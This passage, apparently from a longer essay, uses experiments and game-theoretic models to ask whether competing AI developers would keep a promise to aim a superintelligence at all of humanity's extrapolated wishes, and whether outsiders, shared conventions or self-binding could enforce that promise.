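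Farrell and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would help the hunters a good deal. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 participants, mostly students, at a university in Barcelona. In the main experiment, one member of each pair wrote down which option they intended to choose, the other read the note, and then both chose. The payoffs resembled Aumann's, so a sender gained if their partner cooperated, whatever the sender planned to do. Both players chose the cooperative option 86 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without notes, depending on the exact payoffs. People clearly learned something from the notes, although Aumann's argument suggests they shouldn't have. The effect was weaker in an earlier experiment that Charness reviews, in which both players sent messages. They announced the cooperative choice 81 per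 cent of the time and made it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they couldn't communicate.

Charness also had students send the same kind of note before a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but kept only about one promise in ten. Few receivers trusted them. So the students kept their promises fairly reliably when a sender who expected to be trusted would do best by keeping them, but rarely when the sender would do best by breaking them. A developer that expects to choose alone after winning would also do best by breaking its promise, and has far more at stake than a student earning about ten dollars.

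When Charness had senders choose their move before writing their notes, the notes increased cooperation much less, and behaviour came closer to what Aumann had predicted. Rivals therefore have more reason to doubt a developer that may have privately chosen its target before making the promise.

People can sometimes judge a promise by the speaker's record. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, another experimental study, compared hearing a partner's promise with seeing what that partner had done in the previous round. Seeing the partner's past action was more useful in games where the payoffs gave people little reason to believe a promise. Developers can watch how their rivals treat smaller commitments, but if the first superintelligence permanently decides the outcome, they will have no earlier case of a winner keeping or breaking this promise.

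### Secret projects and reasons to compromise

In a LessWrong discussion about international cooperation and AI arms races, people who started from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) quickly arrived at a prisoner's dilemma. One participant thought that an AI extrapolating the volition of only that participant, a few friends and some trusted authorities would produce a much better future than one extrapolating that of all Americans or all Chinese. Another pointed out that everybody else would prefer their own friends too, and that people include outsiders for the sake of compromise. The reply was that a small, secret project has no need to compromise, and that a team racing to beat its rivals is unlikely to want to include them.

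In the next reply, a commenter asked what other developers facing the same prisoner's dilemma must be deciding in private. The commenter proposed explicit agreements, enforced by surveillance, to change the payoffs so that developers would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. A sceptic doubted that any surveillance could stop the most powerful governments from secretly doing work that might eventually need only a few programmers in a few rooms. The discussion ended with an admission that compliance would be much harder to verify than it is for nuclear weapons. Lie detectors might help, but governments might refuse them even with the future of the galaxy at stake. Nobody suggested that a more obvious target would solve the problem.

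A developer can hide its AI's goal even when the project is public. A commenter in another LessWrong thread observed that if deception is possible, a developer's best strategy is to claim to support CEV while building an AI that serves the developer. The first superintelligence will be built only once, so people can't learn who cheats as they do in many games with hundreds of rounds. The work may also be too complicated for outsiders to tell which goal the developer is pursuing.

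Like Habryka, other LessWrong writers distinguish caring about people from needing their cooperation. They treat altruism as part of a developer's own extrapolated wishes, and compromise as something separate from those wishes.

One of them illustrates the point with a world of two people, one of whom owns a machine that can extrapolate wishes. If the owner truly wants the other person's wishes to count, pointing the machine at the owner alone will give the same result as pointing it at both. If the results differ, the owner cared less about including the other person than the owner supposed. The only remaining reason to point it at both is that the owner promised to in return for help. The owner would have been better off still getting that help just by claiming that both would count, if that had been possible.

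A developer that has won no longer has the strategic reason to comply, because it has already received the help. It still has the altruistic reason, but that reason never required aiming the AI at everyone's values. Soares drew a comforting conclusion from much the same premise, saying that his own extrapolated wishes might include having the AI extrapolate everyone's, but a rival who doubted the premise would be alarmed.

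The argument assumes that extrapolating one person is as safe as extrapolating many. Yudkowsky's careful al-Qaeda programmers would disagree, because they fear acting on errors they can't see in themselves. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* adds that a psychopath's more humane values might prevail after enough reflection, but nobody can count on it, and the risk shrinks as the group grows. A developer with these worries has a selfish reason to extrapolate other people even after winning, but it could get most of that protection from a few thousand people of its own choosing, without including its rivals.

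The writer with the two-person example also proposed an "advisory board" as the extrapolation base. The developer would add anyone with enough political power to get in its way, and the AI would extrapolate the board, including the members' views on who else should count. A critic replied that this would encourage people to prove they could get in the way, whereas "all humans" is a clear line that leaves less room for lobbying. The writer answered that no promise would win cooperation unless people believed it, and that any way of making "I'll include everyone" believable would work equally well for "I'll include the board". The critic replied that credibility seemed like a separate argument. The critic had shown why developers might find it easier to agree on including everyone than on a board, but not why a winner would honour either agreement.

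### Developers who would share if others did

People who would honour others' wishes might still fight, contrary to the first half of cousin_it's dilemma. Suppose a developer would certainly install the all-humanity target if it won. If it trusts its rival to do the same, it gets 0.6 whoever wins and has no reason to race. But if it expects its rival to install a different target, winning is worth 0.6 and losing is worth 0. It may then cut corners, hide its work or sabotage its rival, solely to ensure that the future is shared with everyone.

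cousin_it also leaves out people whose willingness to share depends on what they expect of others. They would share with a rival who would have shared with them, and feel free to take everything from one who would have taken everything. Such people seem to be common. Farrell and Rabin mention studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes acted as though it were a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other player did and not otherwise.

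The example needs only one change to include them. Suppose that guilt lowers a departing winner's payoff by 0.5 if its rival would have kept the promise. The winner then gets 0.5 from departing instead of 1, which is less than the 0.6 it would get by sharing. It still gets 1 if the rival would have departed too. Averaged over winning and losing, a developer that departs alone now gets 0.55 instead of 0.8, and the other payoffs are unchanged. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with two equilibria. Each developer does best by keeping the promise if it expects the other to keep it (0.6 against 0.55), and by departing if it expects the other to depart (0.5 against 0.3).

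A well-known all-humanity target can then give each developer a reason to expect the other to choose it. It can also settle what counts as keeping the promise. Two developers might both be willing to share, but one might think sharing meant one vote for each living person, while the other thought it meant extra weight for whoever paid for the work. Whichever developer won could do what it had always meant by sharing and still look like a cheat to the other. If both have the same obvious target in mind, they avoid that misunderstanding.

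Still, a developer may not comply even when the target is obvious. Departing is safer because a developer that departs doesn't have to rely on its rival's good faith. In Charness's experiment, students who played a stag hunt without passing notes chose the cooperative option 55 to 60 per cent of the time in the first two rounds and 35 to 40 per cent in the last two. They all knew which outcome was best for both players, but many stopped counting on each other to aim for it.

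In the modified example, a developer should keep its promise only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. Suppose it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its rival has no conscience and will break the promise whatever happens. Then it can be at most 75 per cent sure that its rival will keep the promise, however famous CEV becomes, so it will break its own. If both developers have this doubt, the equilibrium in which both keep the promise disappears, and salience once again has nothing to select. Promising won't remove the doubt, because a rival without a conscience would make the same promise.

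If there is only a 10 per cent chance that a rival lacks a conscience, developers with a conscience can reach the equilibrium in which they keep the promise, and an obvious target may help them find it. But each must also believe that the other trusts it. Suppose a developer has a conscience and is sure that its rival has one, but suspects that the rival sees a 25 per cent chance that the developer lacks one. The developer should then expect the rival to break the promise, and will break it too.

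## The reply that outsiders can use an obvious target to enforce it

A developer that wins the race chooses its AI's target alone, but it may still need other people to carry out that choice. Engineers have to run the training, suppliers have to deliver chips and electricity, and a government has to let the work go on. Some of these people might act against a developer that broke its promise if enough others did too. An engineer who resigns alone loses a salary without stopping the project, but if most of the engineers resign and the power company cuts the supply on the same day, they might stop it.

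These outsiders (some of whom work for the developer but have no say over the target) face a coordination game even if the developers do not. They need to know which acts call for resistance, and they could use a famous target to recognize them. The outsiders can change a winner's payoffs directly, which an obvious target can't do, but the target may help them act together. Economists and political scientists developed the theory behind this reply to explain why rulers obey constitutions and why anyone obeys the law.

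### The crown and the policeman

Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes a group of strangers sitting in a circle, wearing name tags. Each writes down one player's name. If they all write the same name, each gets $100, except the player they named, who gets $200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Before they write, someone walks in, puts a big shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. The players may well all name the person in the crown, although the crown has no effect on the payoffs. In a culture whose leaders carry a special staff, they might ignore the crown and name whoever holds the staff.

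Myerson then changes the payoffs so that each player gets $100 every time anyone writes that player's name. Everyone now writes their own name, and a crown would not change that. A developer that has already won is like a player in this second version, but the people whose help it needs may still be in the first.

Myerson thinks that social institutions in general rest on a choice among equilibria. He uses an example from Basu to answer the objection that they rest on force instead. A woman visiting a city for one day gets out of a taxi and pays the driver. If she pays because a policeman would otherwise arrest her, someone still has to explain why he would take the trouble, and why he wouldn't arrest a pedestrian who refused to give the driver $20. His reasons depend on what his colleagues and superiors expect of him. Myerson therefore leaves the policeman out and puts the $20 on the ground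 between the driver and the other person, who then face the same choice as the two claimants in his model of property. The payoffs are the same whether that person is a passenger or a pedestrian, but a shared idea of who owes what can lead the passenger to give up the money and the driver to let the pedestrian keep it.

In notes on Schelling's work, Myerson extends the idea to people in power. Constitutional rules can constrain a leader if people generally believe that breaking them disqualifies the leader. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. If soldiers, clerks and tax collectors each expect the others to stop taking orders, each has good reason to stop too, so nobody of higher rank needs to dismiss the president. An all-humanity target might constrain a developer in the same way if its staff, its suppliers and the officials who oversee it all believed they would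 no longer owe it their help if it abandoned the target.

### A ruler who robs one group at a time

A ruler can try to keep people from acting together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats policing citizens' rights as a coordination problem that is hard to solve because the citizens are in different positions. In the basic game, a ruler can stay in power with the support of either of two groups of citizens. The ruler first decides whether to respect both groups' rights or rob one of them, and each group then decides whether to resist. The ruler falls if both groups resist, but the robbery succeeds if only one does.

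In an invented example of the difficulty, each group starts with 10, loses 4 if it is robbed, and loses 1 if it resists. The ruler robs the first group.

| What the groups do | First group (robbed) | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| both resist | 9 | 9 |
| only the first resists | 5 | 10 |
| only the second resists | 6 | 9 |
| neither resists | 6 | 10 |

The second group does better by keeping quiet, whatever the first group does. The first group knows this and keeps quiet too, since resisting alone would only reduce its payoff from 6 to 5. The ruler can ensure that the second group keeps quiet by giving it part of the loot.

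If the game goes on for years, the second group may be the next victim. Each group can resist any robbery of either one, on the understanding that the other will too. Giving up 1 to help the other group this year is then worthwhile if refusing would mean losing 4, perhaps repeatedly, in later years. A ruler who expects both groups to resist won't rob either, so neither has to give up even the 1. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

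But in another equilibrium, nobody resists because nobody expects help. The groups may also disagree about what counts as robbery. If one group considers a new tax theft and the other considers it fair, the second will stay quiet without thinking it has broken any understanding. A constitution can help by drawing a line that both groups recognize, so that each knows when to resist and when to expect help.

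Weingast applies this analysis to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs with the support of their Tory rivals. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties together invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch must not do. Weingast later observes, in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), that constitutions often come out of crises like this one.

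A winning developer could use the same tactic as the ruler, favoring some groups instead of shutting out the whole world at once. It might give its own country's citizens double weight in the extrapolation, offer an ally one and a half times the normal weight, and tell everyone else that they still counted for something. If people had agreed on one equal vote for each living person, they could see immediately that the developer had broken the agreement, whereas if they had agreed only that the AI should treat humanity fairly, they could argue for months over whether this was fair. Habryka defended the equal-vote rule because its simplicity would make it easier to agree on, and the same simplicity would help people enforce it.

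The favoured ally might still side with the developer. In Weingast's game, the second group helps the first because it may be the next target, but a superintelligence might fix everyone's share permanently. An ally that was sure of its extra weight would then have no reason to fear being targeted later. However, it would have to trust the developer's promise of that weight just after seeing the developer break its promise to everyone else.

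### Why people punish on a stranger's behalf

The groups in Weingast's game can bring down a ruler. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, ask whether people can uphold a legal order with no state behind it. In their model, one seller trades separately with two buyers, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. The seller can sometimes save money at one buyer's expense. A boycott by the victim alone is too weak to prevent this, but a boycott by both buyers would work.

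The buyers may not agree on what counts as cheating. For example, a late delivery may be a disaster for a factory that keeps no spare parts in stock but barely affect another factory. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, and it doesn't need the power to force anyone to comply. Both buyers use its rulings to decide when to boycott.

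The second buyer loses some trade by joining a boycott, even though it has suffered no harm. It joins to show that it still finds the arrangement worth keeping. If it stayed out, the first buyer would conclude that joint punishment was over and would stop taking part, and the seller could then cheat them both. This reasoning works only if each buyer expects the rules to protect it in future. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules must be general and stable, that people must be able to get new kinds of complaint considered, and that rulings can't simply express one party's private judgement.

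A target that includes everyone does well on generality, since everyone who might help punish a departure has a stake in preventing it. But CEV has no institution to rule on what counts as a departure. Someone would have to decide whether a developer had departed from CEV by giving strong preferences extra weight, or by letting its contributors veto the result, as Arbital's article suggests. Two engineers who supported CEV could disagree about this, and one might resign while the other kept working.

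Creating such an institution could be very hard. Hadfield and Weingast's (2014) research review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describes two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor countries and former Soviet states. Aid agencies spent billions of dollars, mostly on copying the laws and courts of rich countries. Hadfield and Weingast say they don't yet know how to build a legal order where none exists, and there has never been one for superintelligence.

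Basu's work on *The Republic of Beliefs* explains why copying a law may achieve little. In his lecture, he recalls that Germany had no speed limit on its autobahns in 1970 and imposed one of 100 kilometres an hour during the oil crisis of 1973. The law was only ink on paper, so drivers who used to go 120 must have slowed down because they expected the police to act on it.

Enforcers need a reason to act too. The enforcer in Basu's three-player game does better by not punishing a departure once it has happened. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu (2021) says that traffic police punish speeding drivers because they fear their own boss will punish them if they don't. He argues that the law is in the end "nothing but a focal point", because everyone's behaviour depends on beliefs about what others will do.

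A law's text doesn't automatically create the beliefs needed to enforce it. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea in an experiment that manipulated what participants believed about their legal environment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough to produce the desired equilibrium, especially in developing countries where enforcement has many gaps. A treaty that named CEV as the only permitted target could fail for the same reason if officials expected one another not to enforce it. Basu's lecture quotes Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, as saying that in establishing the rule of law "the first five centuries are always the hardest", and AI developers may not leave that much time for officials to come to expect enforcement.

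### Two developers and a conditional penalty

In the original two-developer example, a winner got 1 by departing from its promise and 0.6 by keeping it, so it departed. Suppose the outsiders do act together and impose a loss of 0.5 on a winner that departs, but only if its rival had kept the promise.

This changes the payoffs exactly as guilt of the same size did.

| What the developers do | First developer | Second developer |
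|---|---|---|
| both keep the promise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| only the first departs | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| only the second departs | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| both depart | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each developer again does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so there are two equilibria, and salience can select between them. This time the developers only need to believe that outsiders will act, even if they have no conscience themselves.

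Outsiders might well penalize a winner for breaking the promise only if they think the loser would have kept it. They may be eager to defend a developer that kept its word but reluctant to take sides between two cheats. However, the loser never gets to install a target, so outsiders have to guess what it would have done, and the winner can claim that its rival was about to cheat. If outsiders could agree to punish every departure, this excuse would no longer work. A winner that departed would get 0.5 whatever its rival had planned, and both developers would do best by keeping the promise. The developers would no longer have two equilibria to choose between, and an obvious target would matter only to the outsiders.

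The outsiders would have to be reliable. If the chance that they act together is *q*, a winner that departs against an honest rival can expect 1 − 0.5*q*, which is less than 0.6 only if *q* is greater than 0.8. If the outsiders could leave the winner with 0, *q* would only have to exceed 0.4. A famous target could raise *q* by making departures easier to recognize and by giving each outsider more confidence in the others, but it would not increase the penalty.

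### Backers who can desert

One participant in the 2025 LessWrong debate about whose wishes an AI should extrapolate came close to this reply. A sceptic had said that powerful people would never accept equal weights, and the participant answered that this was the reason to campaign for equal weights. Powerful people would try to tilt the decision towards themselves. Everyone else would want to stop them, and would have the best chance of doing so by rallying behind the most obvious demand, that everybody counts equally. The sceptic expected that people like the two of them would hear about any such negotiations only after they were over. The participant replied that AI companies were already choosing values for their models, probably by the same process they would use for the model that mattered most, so the public was already hearing the discussion.

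In an older LessWrong exchange, one person claimed that a team committed in advance to humanity's CEV would attract the most funding. Another replied that a team committed to its own members' wishes might raise more, because like-minded donors would find those wishes closer to their own than humanity's average. The first person promised to oppose such a team, discourage its funders and bomb its headquarters, but said anyone could safely support a project that served everyone. The second answered that nobody can know in advance what CEV will produce, so a rival might want to bomb that project too in order to finish first. This person concluded that anyone seriously trying to build such an AI should work in complete secrecy.

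A project that hides from bombers also hides from people who might hold it to its promise. Donations can attract a developer to the all-humanity target, but they do little to keep it there after it has spent them, so backers need something they can still withdraw.

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) works out when that threat is strong enough. In his model, a leader who wants to rule an island needs captains to fight for him. He promises to pay them after the victory, but by then he would rather keep the money. No higher authority can make him pay, so the captains' only recourse is to refuse to fight for him when the next challenger arrives.

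If the leader deals with each captain separately, he can cheat one and lose only that captain's support, because the others don't find out. Each captain must then worry that the leader has been secretly cutting the payroll, which would make the next battle harder to win. Myerson's remedy is a court where the captains meet regularly. If the leader cheats one captain, all of them can stop trusting him, and a captain's unexplained absence may be enough to warn them. A selfish leader should still want a court, even though it could bring him down, because it lets him make believable promises to a larger army.

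A developer that negotiates privately with each investor, government and senior engineer is like the leader without a court. If it lets them meet and compare what it has told them, they can desert it together, which gives them more reason to believe its promises.

However, Myerson's captains are protecting their own pay. He stresses that the contract is between the leader and the active supporters, not the population. A developer's investors and engineers might likewise be satisfied with a target that extrapolated only their own wishes. They would then enforce something like the "advisory board" of people powerful enough to get in the developer's way. The all-humanity target has one advantage with these people, because a supporter who accepts a shorter list has to worry about being left off the next one.

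### When the winner no longer needs anyone

Myerson's notes include a story from Herodotus about Deioces, a Mede who wanted power and built a reputation as a fair judge. When people from other villages had come to rely on him too, he refused to hear any more cases, and robbery spread. The Medes met, decided they needed a king, and chose Deioces because he was the man everyone was talking about. He had them give him a bodyguard and build a great fortress. Herodotus reports that he remained strict about justice, but the Medes now had much less power to force him to be just.

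Myerson's captains keep their power because new challengers keep arriving. Let *R* be the ruler's yearly income, *λ* the average number of challengers a year, *p* his chance of beating each one, *n* the number of captains, *c* what each battle costs a captain, and *δ* the rate at which he discounts the future. If he pays the captains just enough to make them fight, and cheating one would lose him all of them, Myerson's condition for him to keep paying simplifies to

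*λp*²*R* ≥ (*δ* + *λ*)²*nc*.

With a discount rate of 5 per cent and even odds in battle, a ruler who expects a challenger every five years can make believable promises to an army whose costs per battle are 80 per cent of a year's income. If he expects one every thousand years, the figure is about 10 per cent. If he expects none, *λ* and the left side of the condition are both zero, and he has no reason to pay anybody. A developer whose superintelligence could defeat every future rival would be in the same position as the ruler who expects no challengers.

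The other arguments fail at the same point. Weingast's ruler needs the support of at least one group. If machines could do the work of both groups and defend the palace as well, each group would lose 1 by resisting jointly and achieve nothing, so neither would resist, however clear the constitutional line was. Basu's policeman fears his boss, but a developer that controls a superintelligence might have no boss and need no police. In the two-developer example, the winner departs if outsiders can impose a penalty of less than 0.4. With a penalty of 0.3, for example, departing would give the winner 0.7.

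If everyone knows when the outsiders will lose their power, their threats can also weaken before then. Basu notes that conventions that sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma break down when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody can use it to reward good behaviour in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The two players in Myerson's example avoided this problem because they still had an assurance game to play, but a developer that no longer needs anyone has no such game left.

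Outsiders therefore have the best chance of enforcing the promise while the AI is still in training and the developer depends on its staff, its suppliers and the government. If they noticed in time that the developer had departed from the target, which they might not, they could still penalize it. But a developer that foresaw this could keep its promise until they could no longer hurt it, and then change the target. To prevent that, outsiders would have to refuse to help finish the AI until the developer had accepted safeguards that it couldn't remove later.

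## The reply that developers can bind themselves

A winner that no longer needs its staff, its suppliers or a government can ignore their threats, so its promise would have to hold without those threats. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that parties in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate even when nobody can punish them. The parties might cooperate because they know that they reason alike, because they are the kind of people who keep bargains, or because they can read each other's plans in advance.

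### Twenty friends and a long division

In *Metamagical Themas*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a prisoner's dilemma that he set for twenty friends by letter. Each friend replied with C, for cooperate, or D, for defect, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. The friends couldn't consult one another and played only once. Each friend would earn more by sending D, whatever the others did, but each would get $57 if everyone sent C and only $19 if everyone sent D.

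Hofstadter's argument for sending C starts from arithmetic. Two children who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, even if neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines the right reply to his letter, then twenty rational people must all reach the same reply. Either they all send C and get $57 each, or they all send D and get $19 each. Since each of them prefers $57, reasoning should lead them all to C. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

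Hofstadter thinks you should send C even if the other nineteen replies are already in sealed envelopes. If the envelopes instead held answers to a long division problem you had also worked, and you corrected your own answer from 49 to 39, the answers inside would stay the same, but you would now expect them to be 39. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player treats the other's choice as independent of their own (Fourny, 2017), but Hofstadter's argument does not assume this independence.

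Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to be named in a magazine as a defector. One defector did assume that everybody thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, predicted six or seven cooperators, and worked out that he would make three times as much by defecting.

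A LessWrong commenter later objected that your choice is evidence only about people who reason the same way you do, and that defecting was therefore the right answer to the original letter. In Hofstadter's game, if six people cooperate for their own reasons, a superrational player earns more by cooperating than by defecting only if at least nine of the other players are also superrational.

### Leaving people out as defection

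Several writers have applied this reasoning to CEV. In a LessWrong debate about whether to extrapolate everyone or only a chosen group, one participant said that extrapolating your favourite group was equivalent to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The defender of the chosen group found this more persuasive than Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers, but thought it mattered only if several projects were likely to finish at about the same time. A developer years ahead of its rivals doesn't need their cooperation. The first participant named five organisations already trying to build a general AI, and the defender replied that they would have to be at a similar stage.

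Tomasik rejected this argument because he expected hardly anyone to follow his example. He also thinks his effort does more good on a cause few people share, because plenty of others would support something as general as CEV. Anyone with an unusual cause can say the same, and if they all act on it, each group pushes its own values and they have all defected. But Tomasik could not prevent that by declining to push his own. In his later, friendlier update he wrote that cooperation "is inherently about not getting everything you want".

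Yudkowsky was more confident in 2004. He wrote twice in the same essay that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate on the prisoner's dilemma. The first time, he had just admitted that programmers' technical choices might change the whole future of humanity even if they tried to be fair. The second time, he had set aside everyone who wanted to take over the world and was discussing the careful projects that remained. Both times he was writing about people who already want to avoid a fight.

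An altruist can choose to cooperate, but that doesn't make the other player cooperate. In the two-developer example, a developer that keeps its promise while its rival doesn't averages 0.3, the worst result in the table. If the altruist values the rival's success for its own sake, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky's remark is true of that altruist, but it doesn't give a developer that cares only about its own values a reason to cooperate.

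### How alike a few developers are

Superrational reasoning requires a developer to believe that its own decision is good evidence of what its rivals will decide, but it doesn't require altruism. In the two-developer example, a developer loses 0.2 by keeping its promise and gains 0.3 if its rival complies. It should therefore keep its promise only if doing so adds more than 67 percentage points to its estimate of the chance that the rival will comply. With five equally matched developers, the loss falls to 0.08 and the total gain if the other four comply is 0.48, so a rise of 17 points for each rival would be enough.

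The more parties there are, the less alike they need to be. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers the extreme case in which the universe contains a vast number of civilizations. If your cooperation makes each of a billion distant strangers 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more of them to do so. Oesterheld thinks that superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, because there are far fewer of them, most don't reason this way, and they can influence one another in ordinary ways.

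A race to build superintelligence might involve half a dozen developers. Two laboratories in the same city that hire each other's staff and read the same papers might reason similarly enough for each to infer the other's plans from its own. It is harder to believe that a laboratory could learn much about a foreign defence ministry's plans that way.

Similarity can also spread distrust. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses their button gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should press, and was amazed when Wolf said he would. If you suspect that one person might waver, you waver a little yourself, and then you realize that everyone else is probably wavering for the same reason. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant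 doubt". Holding back makes sense only if each of the others, deciding independently, has at least about an 89 per cent chance of doing the same.

AI systems might resemble one another more than people do. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that software is routinely copied, so an AI may well face a copy or near copy of itself. Rival developers that left the decision to similar AI systems could have better grounds for relying on similarity. Philosophers disagree about whether the systems should cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating with a copy, because it judges an act by what the act indicates. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because it judges an act only by what the act brings about.

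A developer's choice of training could affect which decision theory its AI favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an initial experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6. After reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, the model was more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. Two developers that started with the same model could therefore end up with systems that reason differently.

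### The winner knows too much

Even two perfectly similar developers lose this reason to cooperate once one of them has won, because the loser's plans no longer affect what the winner gets. In Hofstadter's game, by contrast, the other players' sealed replies still affect your winnings.

Oesterheld considers a problem of this kind with a cake machine. One person likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and another likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each may press only one of two buttons. The first gives them some cake, and the second gives the other person 20 per cent more than that. They can't talk, but they reason identically. The machine makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which.

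Suppose a machine will give two people a portion of cake each, and is equally likely to make vanilla or strawberry. One person prefers vanilla and the other prefers strawberry. A portion is worth 2 to the person who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. If both keep their own portions, each averages 1.5. If they agree to give all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, each averages 2. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the agreement requires the strawberry lover to give up their portion for nothing in return.

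Oesterheld thinks both people should have committed themselves in advance to follow the rule whatever they learned. Decision theorists call this being updateless. A winning developer is in the strawberry lover's position, because the agreement was good for it before the race and is now only a disadvantage. It will comply only if it became updateless earlier and has stayed that way.

People's behaviour suggests that this is difficult. Oesterheld cites experiments by Shafir and Tversky, who sometimes told players what their partner had chosen. Players defected 63 per cent of the time when they didn't know their partner's choice, 84 per cent when they knew their partner had cooperated, and 97 per cent when they knew their partner had defected.

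### The developer that keeps bargains

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to be disposed to keep bargains even when breaking them would be more advantageous. Gauthier's "constrained maximizer" keeps fair bargains with others who share this disposition and pursues its own interests with everyone else. It does well because people who can recognize its disposition will cooperate with it but turn away those who would cheat them.

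Binding itself helps a developer only if others can tell that it has done so. Suppose a rival always recognizes a sincere developer but may mistake a cheat for one, and keeps its promise only to developers it believes are sincere. A sincere developer then gets 0.6, while a cheat gets 0.5 if the rival sees through it and 0.8 if the rival doesn't. A developer therefore does better by being sincere only if the rival catches more than two-thirds of cheats. Gauthier hoped that people are transparent enough to one another for honesty to be in their interest, though his argument would not apply to a sufficiently good liar. Companies may be harder to judge than people, since a sincere founder can lose control to a new board or a government.

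Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* compares this argument with Gauthier's 1975 paper on focal points, which is the source of the example of the two London stations. Gauthier thought that ordinary rational choice could explain how two travellers settle on the better-known station, and that only games like the prisoner's dilemma called for constrained maximizers. On this view, an obvious target could help ordinary self-interested developers in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would first have to become constrained maximizers.

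Sugden would rather use one kind of reasoning for both games. He imagines two footballers who must choose a direction at the same moment, one passing the ball and the other running to meet it. They have a 10 per cent chance of a goal if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance if they choose different directions. Their coach tells them to go right. One player asks why, since going right is a good idea only if the other goes right too, and the coach hasn't given the other player a reason either. The coach is answering the question "What should we do?", while the player is asking what to do given what the other will probably do.

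Sugden calls the coach's approach team reasoning, and he sees the constrained maximizer as a practical version of it. Two developers who reasoned as a team would both keep their promises, because each would then get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But the footballers both want a goal, whereas rival developers don't agree on what would count as winning.

Gauthier accepts ordinary rational choice for decisions that involve only one rational agent, and a winner choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0.6 seems to be making that kind of decision. He could answer that the winner is carrying out its part of an earlier bargain. One critic replies that a disposition may be worth acquiring without being worth acting on. If an eccentric offered you ten million dollars to acquire a disposition to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!", you would be sensible to accept. But if your roommate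 shouted it after you had the money, you would gain nothing by tearing out your hair.

If a developer's disposition to keep its promise is truly fixed, it will keep the promise even after winning. A rival therefore has to ask whether the developer could change that disposition once it has won, even if both agree that the disposition was worth having beforehand.

The same critic has a more serious objection to how Gauthier's theory treats weak people. Imagine two men, Big and Little, who can each produce one happy day for himself or two for the other, so they would gain by helping each other. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he does better by burning Little than by cooperating with him, and Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to spare him. Gauthier forbids bargainers to improve their position by making others worse off, but that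 rule protects only people they intend to cooperate with.

Before the race is over, two strong developers each have something to offer the other, so if they are constrained maximizers, they might well strike a bargain and keep it afterwards. They have no such reason to include people with nothing to offer, such as the citizens of a poor country with no computer chips. A developer that kept every bargain it made might still aim its AI only at the values of the dozen parties whose help it had needed.

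### A program that looks for its own text

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a method that doesn't depend on anyone's character. Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Alice and Bob each submit a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

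Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate, and Alice and Bob get 3 each.

If Alice instead hands in a program that always defects, Bob's program finds that the texts differ and defects too, so she gets 1. If she hands in one that always cooperates, Bob's program still defects, and she gets 0. She could get 4 only if Bob's program cooperated while hers defected, which never happens. Neither of them can gain by changing only their own program, so cooperation is an equilibrium. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium and analysed such results in 2004, although other researchers had described the same trick in the 1980s.

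Alice and Bob are no longer playing the original game, in which neither could make their choice depend on the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives familiar examples of arrangements with a similar effect, such as shops' promises to match a competitor's price and contracts that each side must honour if the other does. Those promises can usually be enforced in court, whereas Alice and Bob need only a computer that runs the programs they submitted.

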